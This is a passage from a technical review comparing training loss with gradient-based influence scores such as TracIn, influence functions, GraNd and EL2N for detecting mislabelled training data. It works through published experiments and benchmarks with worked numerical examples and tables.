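| Wrong label | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 2.91 |

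At epoch 5, this part of the score separates the mislabelled image from the hard one no better than the loss does. Summed over the five epochs, the score is about twice as high for the mislabelled image, and the summed loss is 2.1 times as high. In this example, most of TracIn's advantage over a final loss would come from summing over training, which a loss score can also do. A comparison of influence with loss is therefore hard to interpret unless both use the same checkpoints.

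Garima and colleagues likewise recommend using checkpoints from the part of training where the loss falls steadily. They warn that checkpoints after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny. Using only the final model could give noisy scores. In their MNIST experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the last one did.

This problem is worse for the influence function, because its derivation requires a fully trained model. Strictly, only the average gradient has to be zero, so in a model too simple to memorise, individual gradients can stay large and cancel out. In the earlier example of 100 cat photographs, each correct label pulled with a strength of 0.2 and each wrong one with a strength of 0.8 in the opposite direction. Self-influence can still use that difference to tell them apart. In a large network, however,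 training can drive every individual gradient close to zero.

The Hessian only partly offsets the shrinking gradient. In a logistic classifier, each example contributes to the Hessian in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which also shrinks as the model becomes confident. If every example is equally well fitted, self-influence therefore falls roughly in line with $1-p$ rather than its square. But a Hessian close to zero is difficult to invert reliably, and in a network that has not fully converged it may have negative curvature in some directions. Koh and Liang stabilize the calculation by adding a small constant $\lambda$, called damping. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend adding damping to the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. Once $\lambda$ is larger than what remains of the Hessian, self-influence is close to the squared gradient norm divided by $\lambda$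 and loses most of its information about leverage.

Influence estimates were still useful with damping in Koh and Liang's test. They trained a small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, stopped before it had converged and used a damping of 0.01. Estimated and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training images. The network had only 2,616 parameters, fewer than it had training images, so it's doubtful whether the result carries over to networks large enough to memorise all their training data.

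### Gradient norms and error norms

Two well-known scores use the same quantities without summing over training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed them to find examples that a network can do without. The gradient-norm score, GraNd, is the average length of an example's gradient at an early epoch $t$, and the error-norm score, EL2N, is the average length of its error:

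$$\text{GraNd}_t = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell(w_t,z)\rVert, \qquad \text{EL2N}_t = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(w_t,x)-y\rVert.$$

The averages run over networks trained from different random starting points, ten of them in the paper's experiments.

GraNd can be justified in terms of influence. Paul and colleagues proved that removing an example from one training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. The constant is the same for every removed example. An example with a small norm must therefore have a small effect, but one with a large norm may also have a small effect, since its gradient may point in a direction that hardly affects the loss on other examples.

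EL2N approximates GraNd when the gradients of the class scores are roughly perpendicular and have similar lengths for all examples. According to Paul and colleagues, the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs. It discards the feature factor. For two classes and one network, EL2N is $\sqrt2\,(1-e^{-\ell})$, so it ranks examples exactly as the loss does. Averaging over networks can make the rankings differ slightly. An example whose label has a probability of 0.3 in each of two networks has a higher EL2N than one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02, but a lower average loss. This is because the logarithm gives more weight to the probability of 0.02.

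The table compares the scores for a two-class model, using last-layer gradients and writing $q$ for $1-p_{\text{label}}$. The final row uses the logistic form.

| Score | Part that depends on the error | Part that depends on the features | Usual time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | $-\ln(1-q)$ | none | one checkpoint, or averaged over training |
| EL2N | $\sqrt2\,q$ | none | early, averaged over networks |
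| GraNd | $\sqrt2\,q$ | $\lVert h(x)\rVert$ | early, averaged over networks |
| TracIn self-influence | $2q^2$ | $\lVert h(x)\rVert^2$ | summed over checkpoints |
| Influence-function self-influence | $q^2$ | $h(x)^\top H^{-1}h(x)$ | final model |

On this scale, EL2N belongs with the loss, although it is usually grouped with gradient methods. It therefore takes less compute than GraNd. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) notes that EL2N can reuse the predictions from ordinary training, while GraNd, which the paper defines with a squared norm, needs an extra forward and backward pass for every example in every scoring epoch.

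The feature factor can also dominate the ranking. In an untrained network with ten classes, the error length is about 0.95 for every example, whatever its label, so any large differences in GraNd must come from the features. The first version of Paul and colleagues' paper reported that GraNd worked surprisingly well before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced that result to a software bug and compared GraNd in untrained networks with the norm of the input image, which contains no information about the label. The corrected version of the original paper reports that scores from untrained networks perform poorly.

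After a few epochs of training, the scores contain useful information, but about difficulty in general. Paul and colleagues discarded the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores and slightly improved test accuracy. They also trained networks on 40% of the data at a time, moving a window up the ranking. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images even with the original labels, and more when they randomised 10% of the labels. As with loss, the top of the ranking contained both mislabelled images and correctly labelled ones with unusual backgrounds or odd camera angles.

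Paul and colleagues also compared GraNd and EL2N with published memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 and found no correlation. However, Ravikumar and colleagues' summed loss correlated strongly with such scores on the same dataset. A gradient-based score therefore does not necessarily track memorisation, and the period over which a score accumulates may matter more for this purpose than whether it uses gradients or losses.

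## What did the papers that proposed influence scores show?

The best-known evidence that influence scores find wrong labels better than training loss is a spam email experiment in Koh and Liang's paper. Later papers often used the same task to test new influence scores, but they mostly compared these scores with one another and left out training loss.

### The spam experiment

Koh and Liang used Enron1, a public collection of spam and genuine emails. They trained logistic regression on the word counts of 4,147 emails and kept 1,035 for testing. Before training, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, or about 415. They then simulated a reviewer who checks the training emails in order and corrects each flipped label they reach. They compared three orders: by self-influence, by training loss and random.

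For each share of the training set checked, they recorded how many flipped labels the reviewer had found and the model's accuracy on the test emails. Self-influence outperformed both loss and random checking. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different labels flipped, and the share of flipped labels found varied so little that the error bars are invisible on their graph. The order of the methods is therefore reliable for this dataset. The size of the gap is harder to state because they published the results as curves, without numbers.

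### Why rare words favour influence

Many words in a collection of emails, such as names, product codes and misspellings, occur only once or twice. A linear model has a separate weight for each word. Hundreds of emails help set the weight of a common word like "meeting", but the weight of a word that appears in a single email depends mainly on that email and on the penalty that keeps weights small. The model can therefore use such words to fit the email's label, whether or not the label is correct.

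Suppose a spam email is labelled "genuine". Its common words alone would give that label a probability of 0.05, but it also contains 20 words found in no other email. With a penalty of $\tfrac12 w^2$ on each weight $w$, training gives each of these 20 words a weight of about 0.21. Together they raise the probability of "genuine" to 0.79, and the loss falls from 3.00 to 0.24. The table compares this email with two correctly labelled ones whose common words alone give a probability of 0.5. Self-influence is $(1-p)^2\,x^\top H^{-1}x$, with $H$ summed over the emails. The calculation assumes that the common words add 0.1 to the feature factor, $x^\top H^{-1}x$.

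| Email | Label's probability from common words alone | Label's probability after training | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, 20 unique words | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.213 |
| Correct label, 20 unique words | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.079 |
| Correct label, no unique words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.025 |

Loss ranks the ordinary email as most suspect, well above the mislabelled one. Self-influence ranks the mislabelled email first because it multiplies that email's remaining error by a large feature factor. It also moves the correctly labelled email with unique words above the ordinary one, but leaves it below the mislabelled one, because the wrong label is harder for the model to fit.

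Word-count models make this kind of memorisation easy. The spam classifier that Rubinstein and Hopkins later tested had about four features for every five emails. An image network has no such list of one-off features, so influence's advantage on spam may not extend to images.

Koh and Liang also showed only that influence beats the loss of a model on its own training data. They did not compare it with held-out loss, which is the loss on an email from a model trained without that email. A model trained without the mislabelled email would give it a loss of 3.00, compared with 0.69 for each of the other two. Cross-validation gives a held-out loss for every email by splitting the data into, say, ten parts and measuring the loss on each part with a model trained on the other nine. The ten training runs take little compute for logistic regression.

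In another of their experiments, correctly labelled examples had very high influence. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, which left three who had returned and one who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. When they traced one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The scores correctly identified the cause of the error, but the four records were accurate, so a reviewer would have found no wrong labels among them.

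### TracIn on photographs and digits

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on neural networks, with more realistic errors. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's original labels, then changed the labels of 10% of the training images, giving each image the wrong class that this network scored highest. For example, a cat that looks a little like a dog would be labelled "dog" rather than "ship". Such errors depend on the image and tend to be harder to detect than uniform noise. A ResNet-56 trained on the corrupted labels had a test accuracy of 87.0%, down from 93.4%.

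TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions found less than 50%, as did representer points, a method that refits the last layer and expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from training images. A reviewer who checked the first 20%, or 10,000 images, would therefore find over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors with TracIn, under 2,500 with either alternative, and about 1,000 with a random selection. Correcting the errors found with TracIn also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other two methods.

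Training loss was not among the baselines. Its performance would have depended heavily on when it was measured. By the end of training, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted labels, so it must have fitted at least about 96% of the wrong ones, and final loss would probably have been a poor detector. Influence functions had the same disadvantage, since they use only the final model.

TracIn used nine checkpoints, saved every 30 epochs. The step size fell tenfold after epochs 90, 180 and 240, so the first three checkpoints carried about 90% of the weight in the sum. Weighting all nine equally gave similar results, presumably because labels that the network has already fitted add little to the score at later checkpoints. TracIn's lead may therefore come largely from measuring earlier in training. The score used only last-layer gradients, so the average loss over the same nine checkpoints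 would have contained much of the same information. That average is the most important baseline missing from the experiment.

They did find a good reason to use several checkpoints. Mislabelled deer and frogs were more common near the top of the ranking at the 30th checkpoint, and mislabelled trucks were more common there at the 150th. The researchers suggest that the network learns different classes at different times. The same reasoning supports averaging the loss over training.

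Garima and colleagues also noticed that loss strongly affects influence scores. When they used TracIn to explain predictions on text and on ImageNet, they removed misclassified training examples from the lists of influential examples. Misclassified examples have a high loss and therefore a large gradient, so they appeared influential for many unrelated predictions and hid more specific patterns.

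The MNIST experiment used a network with 240,000 parameters, small enough to compute TracIn at every training step and to apply influence functions to all the parameters. TracIn again found more errors than influence functions and representer points for each number of examples inspected. Computing it at every step worked only slightly better than using checkpoints. This network had memorised much less than the one for CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 89.94% on the corrupted training set and 89.95% on test data. Most mislabelled examples probably still had a high loss at the end of training, so even final loss might have been a strong baseline.

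### Tests of newer influence scores

Three papers from 2025 use mislabelled data to test improvements to these methods. Each paper includes TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection and then applies a correction similar to the inverse Hessian.

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, try to fix a problem with the standard formula, which gives no influence to an example the model fits perfectly. They change each label gradually from a baseline to its recorded value, update the model at several points along the way, and add up the influence. In the detection test, the baseline for each example is the prediction of a model after one update to increase the loss on that example.

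Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, treat influence as a statistical test. They record gradients during training from batches with and without an example, and score the example as more influential the easier it is to tell the two sets apart. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn how much weight to give each layer's gradients. They start from an existing method's ranking, assume that its top examples are roughly right, and adjust the weights to make those examples stand out more.

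| Score tested | Data and network | Wrong labels | Result | Loss baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated influence | 1,000 MNIST digits, four-layer network | 10%, random | AUROC 0.885; influence functions 0.869, TRAK 0.866, TracIn 0.853 | no |
| Integrated influence | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 10%, random | AUROC 0.736; TRAK 0.728, TracIn 0.677 | no |
| f-INE | MNIST, one hidden layer | 20%, random | recall level with TracIn, 3.8% above influence functions, 13.9% above TRAK | no |
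| f-INE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 20%, random | recall level with TracIn, 14.0% above influence functions, 10.2% above TRAK | no |
| Learned layer weights | 50,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-18 | 10% | AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.615 for TracIn and from 0.597 to 0.677 for TRAK | no |
| Learned layer weights | the same images, ViT-B/16 | 10% | AUROC rose from 0.713 to 0.836 for TracIn and from 0.801 to 0.835 for TRAK | no |

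Some of these gains are too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues had only 100 wrong labels in each dataset, so an AUROC of about 0.88 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Integrated influence beat the next-best method by 0.016 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10, and they describe the AUROCs as similar. Influence functions ran out of memory on CIFAR-10.

The papers also give conflicting results on which influence method is better. TracIn clearly beat TRAK in both experiments by Panda and colleagues, but TRAK beat TracIn in both detection tests by Yang and colleagues and, with unweighted gradients, on both networks that Li and colleagues tested. Differences between versions of TracIn may explain part of this. Li and colleagues used a common simplification that takes gradients from one trained model and so loses the benefit of summing over training. On ResNet-18, this version ranked a wrong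 label above a correct one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Switching to ViT-B/16, an image transformer, raised TracIn's AUROC by 0.169, more than learning layer weights did on either network. TracIn results from different networks or checkpoints are therefore no easier to compare than loss results.

Scores can also change between training runs. Panda and colleagues trained a network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. The first image had high influence when it came early in training and much lower influence when it came later. Across several random seeds, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn selected noticeably different sets of influential examples, while f-INE was more consistent. An inspection list from a single run therefore depends partly on chance. Loss has a similar problem, since Panda and colleagues also found that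 the loss on individual test examples differed greatly between runs.

Many published models come without checkpoints, so the full version of TracIn can't be used on them. For these models, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) propose a more direct measurement in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They continue training the final model with and without an example, compare the results and average over different random orders of the data. The resulting scores can detect mislabelled examples, but repeating this training for each example takes too much computation for routine use.

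They therefore used the scores as a standard for judging methods that need less computation. Simple products of gradients agreed well with the scores at first, but less well as the extra training went on. Adding the Hessian, as influence functions do, made the agreement steadier, but it was never as close as that of the gradient products at their best. This is evidence against assuming that a more elaborate influence score is always better.

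### Scores that use trusted examples

Cross-influence can find training examples that cause mistakes on data with known labels. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) applied it to label errors that affect one group more than others. Using only MNIST's 4s and 9s, they relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, which made about a tenth of the training labels wrong. They trained a small convolutional network and scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network misclassified. They used only the diagonal of the Hessian to keep the calculation manageable.

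At one threshold, the score flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (about 1,070) and 0.40% of the correct ones (about 42), so 96% of the flags were right. However, the set-up was favourable. There were only two classes, all the errors were items from one class labelled as the other, and Jørgensen and colleagues had chosen the network that showed the clearest sensitivity to flipped labels.

The same approach worked much less well on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The network had to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the experimenters relabelled 20% of the positive cases as negative. Mislabelled scans tended to score higher, but so did many correctly labelled ones. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, and some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest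 that the network may not have learned the images well enough, and that using a Hessian for the last layer alone may have made the scores less reliable.

Neither experiment included training loss. This kind of cross-influence uses trusted test labels, which an ordinary loss ranking does not have. A fair loss baseline would use them too, for instance by training a small model on the trusted data and measuring its loss on each suspect label.

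Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that the effect of a training example on the loss on a test example closely tracks the reverse effect, which is how training on the test example would change the loss on the training example. For logistic regression on three image datasets, the correlation between the two effects was at least 0.967. They therefore train the finished model a little further on a small clean set and measure how much the loss on each training example changes.

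After training, a network might have a loss of 0.05 both on a cat it has memorised as "dog" and on a rare but correctly labelled cat. A few training steps on clean photographs might then raise the first loss to 0.90 and lower the second to 0.04. The change in loss therefore distinguishes the two images, even though their losses were equal at the end of training. This score estimates influence but needs only two loss readings for each training example, so loss methods and influence methods differ partly in how and when they measure the loss.

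Ko and colleagues also tested their method on the related task of finding test images that had leaked into CIFAR-10's training data. It detected all of them, while the older methods did worse, with influence functions detecting 30% and TracIn none. This is probably because the network had already fitted the leaked images, so they had almost no gradient, as happens with memorised wrong labels.

### The missing loss baseline

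Researchers who propose influence scores usually want to know which training examples explain a prediction. They can't check the answer directly, so they plant wrong labels and test whether the mislabelled examples get high self-influence. Garima and colleagues describe finding the planted labels as "just an evaluation approach" and acknowledge that other detectors exist, including one based on loss. Wei, Padhi and colleagues call it a proxy task. Comparing influence scores only with one another makes sense for this purpose, but the results are not evidence that influence is the best way to find wrong labels.

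Zhu and Cangelosi come close to making that claim. They write in their review that self-influence has a stronger theoretical basis than "simpler heuristics (e.g., loss magnitude)", but they do not test loss in their experiments. In one experiment, they changed 10% of the labels at random and plotted how many errors self-influence found as the inspection budget rose from 10% to 50%. In another, they inspected the 20 images with the highest self-influence in the unmodified MNIST training set and judged 16 of them to be mislabelled or ambiguous. One image labelled "2" was barely legible and looked more like a "1".

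Sixteen out of 20 is far more than a random sample of MNIST would contain. But the count includes both wrong labels and hard examples, and the 20 images with the highest loss might have looked much the same. Ravikumar and colleagues found similar problems at the top of their summed-loss ranking for CIFAR-100. A stronger theoretical basis would matter in practice only if it helped find more errors for the same amount of checking.

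The spam test is therefore the only one of these experiments that directly shows that the final training loss can miss errors that influence finds, and it used a linear model with many rare features. The experiments on neural networks show that self-influence can detect wrong labels, sometimes well and sometimes barely, but they don't show whether loss would have detected fewer.

Comparing figures across papers cannot fill this gap. On CIFAR-10, Ravikumar and colleagues' summed loss had an AUROC of 0.987 with 10% uniform noise, while TracIn had 0.677 with 10% random flips in the test by Yang and colleagues. But the first network trained on 50,000 images and the second on 1,000. A network learns general patterns poorly from so few examples, so any score separates errors from merely hard images less reliably.

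## What do benchmarks that include both kinds of score find?

Several benchmarks have tested loss, or scores similar to it, alongside scores based on gradients. On time series, loss clearly beat influence scores. On images, scores that track the model's confidence during training beat gradient norms. On text and tabular data, no method clearly won. These benchmarks used different models, label errors and measures of success, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

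### Finding flipped labels in time series

*Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2020) compares loss with influence functions and representer points on three datasets. The largest has 45,000 synthetic training series, each labelled by whether it contains an anomaly, such as a sudden peak. Character Trajectories has 1,383 recordings of pen movements, each labelled as one of 20 letters. FordB has 2,520 recordings of engine noise in two classes. Mercier and colleagues flipped some of the labels, trained a network on each dataset, and counted the flips a reviewer would find by checking the top of each method's ranking. The table gives the results when 10% of labels were wrong and the reviewer checked 10% of the data.

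| Dataset | Loss | Best influence variant | Class-by-class absolute influence | Best representer variant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomalies | 94.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 11.7% | 9.4% |
| Character Trajectories | 87.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 38.4% | 8.7% |
| FordB | 70.9% | 45.7% | 29.1% | 9.4% | 11.4% |

The second column overstates how well influence scores would work in practice, because it reports the best of six variants for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. A reviewer who always used the class-by-class absolute version would have found only 29% of the errors in FordB.

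Loss also did well when 25% of labels were wrong. A reviewer who checks 10% of the data can then find at most 40% of the errors. Ranking by loss found between 38.5% and 39.4% of all the errors, so more than 95% of the labels checked were wrong. The best influence variants found between 28.9% and 35.3%. Influence caught up with loss only when a very large share of the data was checked. With 10% of labels wrong and half the data checked, the best influence variant found one more error than loss on each of the two smaller datasets.

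These results are weaker evidence about Koh and Liang's method than they appear to be, because Mercier and colleagues did not use self-influence. Their influence scores are positive for some examples and negative for others. Self-influence has the same sign for every example, at least when the Hessian has no negative curvature, so these scores must measure effects on other examples. Mercier and colleagues tested six variants, ranking the data by lowest score, highest score or largest absolute value, with scores computed either over the whole set or class by class.

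The variants that kept the sign were inconsistent across datasets. On the synthetic data, 83% of the errors were among the highest scores and 12% among the lowest. On FordB, 9% were among the highest and 46% among the lowest. A reviewer who didn't already know which labels were wrong couldn't have told which end of the ranking to check.

Taking absolute values removes that problem, but effects on different classes can still cancel out. If a handwritten "a" is labelled "d", training on it might raise the total loss on the other a's by 3.0 and lower the total loss on the d's by 2.5. The sum is only 0.5, so the example looks almost harmless despite its large effect on the a's. This may be why absolute influence found 52% of the errors in the 20-class character data when computed over the whole set, and 81% when computed class by class.

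How effects are combined matters for other influence estimates too. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) used TracIn estimates to rank examples in four ways, on three image datasets and three tabular ones. One ranking used self-influence, and the other three combined each example's effects on trusted validation data. Self-influence was the best at finding uniform noise, and the plain sum of effects on the validation data was the worst, which they attribute to effects cancelling out. Self-influence might therefore have done better than the variants that Mercier and colleagues chose, but Myrtakis and colleagues did not test loss, so it's unclear whether self-influence would have matched it.

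Loss did worse than chance at finding errors in the synthetic data when half the labels were wrong. The network's accuracy was 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. It had mostly learned to predict the wrong class, so it gave wrong labels low losses. The half of the data with the highest losses contained only 17% of the errors, while the half with the highest influence scores contained 83%. Mercier and colleagues take this as a sign that influence does not depend strongly on whether the model has learned the task.

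That conclusion seems wrong, because checking the half with the lowest losses would also have found 83% of the errors. If someone flips half the labels in a two-class dataset at random, the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones, so nothing in the data shows which half to check. On FordB with half the labels wrong, the network was 50% accurate, and checking by loss or influence did little better than checking at random.

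The character data shows that training loss can detect errors well even when half the labels are wrong. The network reached 88% accuracy, and the half of the data with the highest losses contained 96% of the errors, compared with 91% for the best influence variant. With 20 classes, the true label can still be far more common than any single wrong one. This fits the condition that Gui and colleagues derived for the small-loss criterion, which fails in a two-class problem once half the labels are wrong.

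Loss and influence also missed slightly different errors. Mercier and colleagues rescaled the scores and added them. With 10% of the character labels wrong and 10% of the data checked, adding one influence variant to loss raised the number of errors found from 121 to 124 out of 138. The gain was negligible on the synthetic data.

### Scores recorded throughout training

Seedat and colleagues built a larger benchmark, H-CAT, to compare 13 scores on eight kinds of hard example. These include wrong labels, images with added noise, images from an unrelated dataset, and valid images with an odd crop or zoom. They altered a known share of the examples in MNIST or CIFAR-10, trained one of two networks, and measured how well each score picked out the altered examples. They ran more than 14,000 combinations of score, kind of alteration, share altered, dataset, network and random seed. They also tested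 two tabular datasets.

The best general-purpose scores were Data Maps, Data-IQ and the area under the margin. For finding hard examples, Data Maps and Data-IQ rely mainly on the average probability that the network gives to the recorded label during training. H-CAT's loss score averages the negative logarithm of the same probabilities over epochs, which gives more weight to very low ones. Suppose a network gives one label a probability of 0.5 in each of ten epochs, and another label 0.9 in nine epochs and 0.0001 in the tenth. The second label has a higher average probability (0.81 against 0.5) but also a higher average loss (1.02 against 0.69), so the loss score ranks it as more suspect while the average probability ranks it as less suspect.

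| | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every epoch | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 in nine epochs, 0.0001 in one | 0.81 | 1.02 |

The first label is more suspect by average probability, but a single bad epoch makes the second more suspect by average loss. This may be one reason averaging probabilities works well. But the differences among closely related scores were small, and Seedat and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between scores of the same type.

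GraNd, the early gradient norm, did well when few examples were altered but fell behind simpler scores as the share of altered examples rose. When Seedat and colleagues repeated training, its rankings were also less consistent between runs than the most consistent ones, which were based on probabilities, margins, losses and distances between feature vectors. GraNd's weaker results may be partly due to how H-CAT computes it. Paul and colleagues averaged GraNd over ten networks, but H-CAT leaves out methods that need repeated training, so its version presumably uses a single network.

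H-CAT doesn't test influence functions or TracIn. Its only gradient scores are GraNd and the variance of gradients (VoG). VoG measures how much the gradient with respect to an image's pixels varies during training, so it doesn't estimate the example's effect on the model. Seedat and colleagues also left out Data Shapley, which values an example by how much it improves models trained on different subsets of the data. They cite evidence that it is infeasible to compute on image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 with more than 1,000 examples.

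H-CAT also provides little evidence about whether scores can tell wrong labels from hard examples. Apart from one combined example in an appendix, each test alters the data in only one way. A score that flags every unusual example would therefore do well on both the test for wrong labels and the test for oddly cropped images, although a detector of label errors should do well only on the first.

Uniform label noise was much easier to detect than instance-dependent noise. For instance-dependent noise, an image's distance from the centre of its labelled class worked very well, which suggests that the features contain useful information that is not reflected in the loss. However, Seedat and colleagues give a handwritten 1 labelled "7" and an automobile labelled "truck" as examples of this noise, and errors like these may depend more on the class than on the individual image.

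### Realistic errors in text and tables

George and colleagues tested loss, self-influence and TracIn on the same data, features and underlying models. Their benchmark has ten detectors and 19 text and tabular datasets. The models are linear classifiers (with nonlinear features added for the tabular data) and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. For each combination, they tried 12 random settings of the detector, 12 of the final classifier and ten thresholds for deleting examples, which is partly why they trained about three million models.

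Each dataset came in two versions. In one, George and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels at random. In the other, the labels came from automatic rules, such as the "pleasant" rule for film reviews. When several rules covered an example, the example got the majority label.

In their main test, George and colleagues deleted the examples each detector rated most suspect, trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured its loss on clean test data. They rescaled this loss so that 200 stands for training on all the data and 100 for training only on the correctly labelled examples. A score of 150 therefore means that the detector gave half the benefit of removing exactly the mislabelled examples. The box plots of the detectors' scores overlap heavily. AGRA, which compares an example's gradient with those of other examples, looked best overall, but they conclude that there is no clear winner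 and that the best detector varies by dataset.

They also tested correcting labels instead of deleting examples. Correcting the 10% of labels ranked most suspect usually gave a better classifier than correcting a random 10%, so the rankings contain useful information. However, the share of errors that 10% can cover depends on how many labels are wrong. On a set of Hausa texts with 50% of labels wrong, it can cover at most a fifth of the errors. On a set of text messages with 3% wrong, it is more than three times the number of errors, so even a mediocre ranking could find most of them.

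A detector's results on random noise did not predict its results on errors from labelling rules. The errors from rules were usually harder to deal with, because they follow patterns that a model can't distinguish from the real patterns in the data. This weakens the case for choosing a detector by its results on planted noise, the test used in most comparisons of loss and influence.

Tuning was another obstacle because it depended on clean validation labels. When George and colleagues chose the settings with a clean validation set, deleting the examples flagged as mislabelled improved the final classifier for most detectors and datasets. The improvement disappeared when the validation labels had the same kinds of error as the training labels, and tuning then often led to no deletions.

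The "pleasant" rule shows how this happens. Suppose a validation set has 100 reviews containing "pleasant", all labelled positive, but five are really negative. A classifier trained on all the data gives each review a 0.99 probability of being positive, while one trained after deletion gives 0.95.

| Average validation loss | Trained on all data | Trained after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the rule | 0.01 | 0.05 |
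| Correct labels | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A classifier that learned the rule's mistakes scores better against the rule's labels, so only scores against the correct labels show that deletion helped. George and colleagues point out that using clean labels just to choose settings wastes them, since a model could also be trained on them.

A follow-up shows that the loss baseline in this benchmark could have been stronger. Chibane and colleagues used the same 19 datasets and four detectors, including loss but no influence score. They calibrated each model on held-out data, adjusting its probabilities to match how often each class occurs, and this significantly improved detection. In a small illustration, one of two classes made up 10% of the data, and each class had five wrong labels. The ten most suspect examples all came from the smaller class without calibration, but came from both classes with it.

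For a single two-class model, calibration can't reverse the order of two examples with the same recorded label, because it adjusts their probabilities consistently. It helps a loss ranking by moving one class relative to the other. Ranking each class separately has a similar purpose, but it made no consistent difference in George and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that ranking by class, unlike calibration, forces the detector to remove the same share of every class, even those with few errors.

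Other recent tests also compared only one kind of score. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025), which is mainly about compressing gradients, flipped 20% of the labels in five text-classification tasks but compared only influence estimates. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) also compared only influence methods, which scored each example by its estimated effect on a clean validation set.

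### Why the comparisons disagree

The table sets the three benchmarks beside the spam experiment, in which influence beat loss.

| Comparison | Model | Label errors | Loss score | Gradient or influence score | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | linear, on word counts | random flips | one reading after training | self-influence | errors found within a budget |
| Mercier and colleagues | neural networks on time series | flips | apparently one reading | effects on other examples | errors found within a budget |
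| Seedat and colleagues | image networks | uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent | average over epochs | GraNd, VoG | altered examples found |
| George and colleagues | linear and boosted trees | random and rule-made | one reading after training | self-influence, TracIn | mainly test loss after deletion or correction |

The type of noise can't easily explain why influence did better on spam and loss did better on time series. Both experiments flipped 10% of the labels, and the emails, the synthetic series and the engine recordings all have two classes, so each example had only one possible wrong label. But the experiments used different influence scores and different models.

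The choice of model affects the comparison because final loss detects wrong labels only if the model has not fitted them. In the spam experiment, rare words probably let the linear classifier fit individual emails, which lowers the loss on wrong labels and gives self-influence an advantage. The network that Mercier and colleagues trained on the synthetic series fitted individual examples less closely. With 10% of labels wrong, loss separated the wrong labels from the correct ones almost perfectly, so there were few errors that influence could find and loss could not.

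George and colleagues also used linear models on text, which might be expected to favour self-influence, but their set-up limits memorisation and so should bring the rankings by loss and self-influence closer together. They reduced the vocabulary before training, from 13,500 words to 1,370 for the text messages and from 74,000 to 10,100 for the film reviews. If they dropped the rarest words, as is common, they removed the features that make it easiest to memorise a single message. They also tuned the penalty on large weights and stopped training when the loss on held-out data no longer fell.

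Better models also give better detectors, whichever score is used. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) ranked held-out text by the loss of a fine-tuned language model. Across many models and settings on one dataset of tweets, a model's loss explained 94% of the variation in detection precision on a log-linear scale. George and colleagues found that all their detectors worked better on datasets where the underlying model classified better. In Mercier and colleagues' experiment with 10% noise, loss found the most errors on the dataset with the highest test accuracy and the fewest on the dataset with the lowest. Replacing a weak model may therefore help more than replacing loss with influence.

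Both kinds of score depend on when they are measured. In George and colleagues' benchmark, loss comes from the trained model while TracIn sums gradients over training, so either the gradients or the summing could explain a difference between them. The area under the margin is a fairer comparison for TracIn, since it also accumulates over training but needs no gradients. George and colleagues single it out as one of the more promising methods for models other than neural networks. H-CAT averages loss over epochs but includes neither influence functions nor TracIn. The most useful test would be whether self-influence finds more errors than average loss with the same model and checkpoints, and none of these benchmarks includes it.

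Measuring influence earlier can make it worse at finding label errors. Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in tabular data without changing its labels. On the Jannis dataset, self-influence in the first epoch identified every example of the rare class, while self-influence summed over all ten epochs identified almost none. They count the early result as a success because they wanted to find rare examples, but each of those examples would be a false alarm for a reviewer looking for wrong labels.

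Ravikumar and colleagues add up gradients until the network's weights reach their largest overall size, and report state-of-the-art detection of mislabelled examples. They had reported the same for summed loss a year earlier. Summed loss already had an AUROC of at least 0.985 on uniform noise, which leaves little room for other scores to do better.

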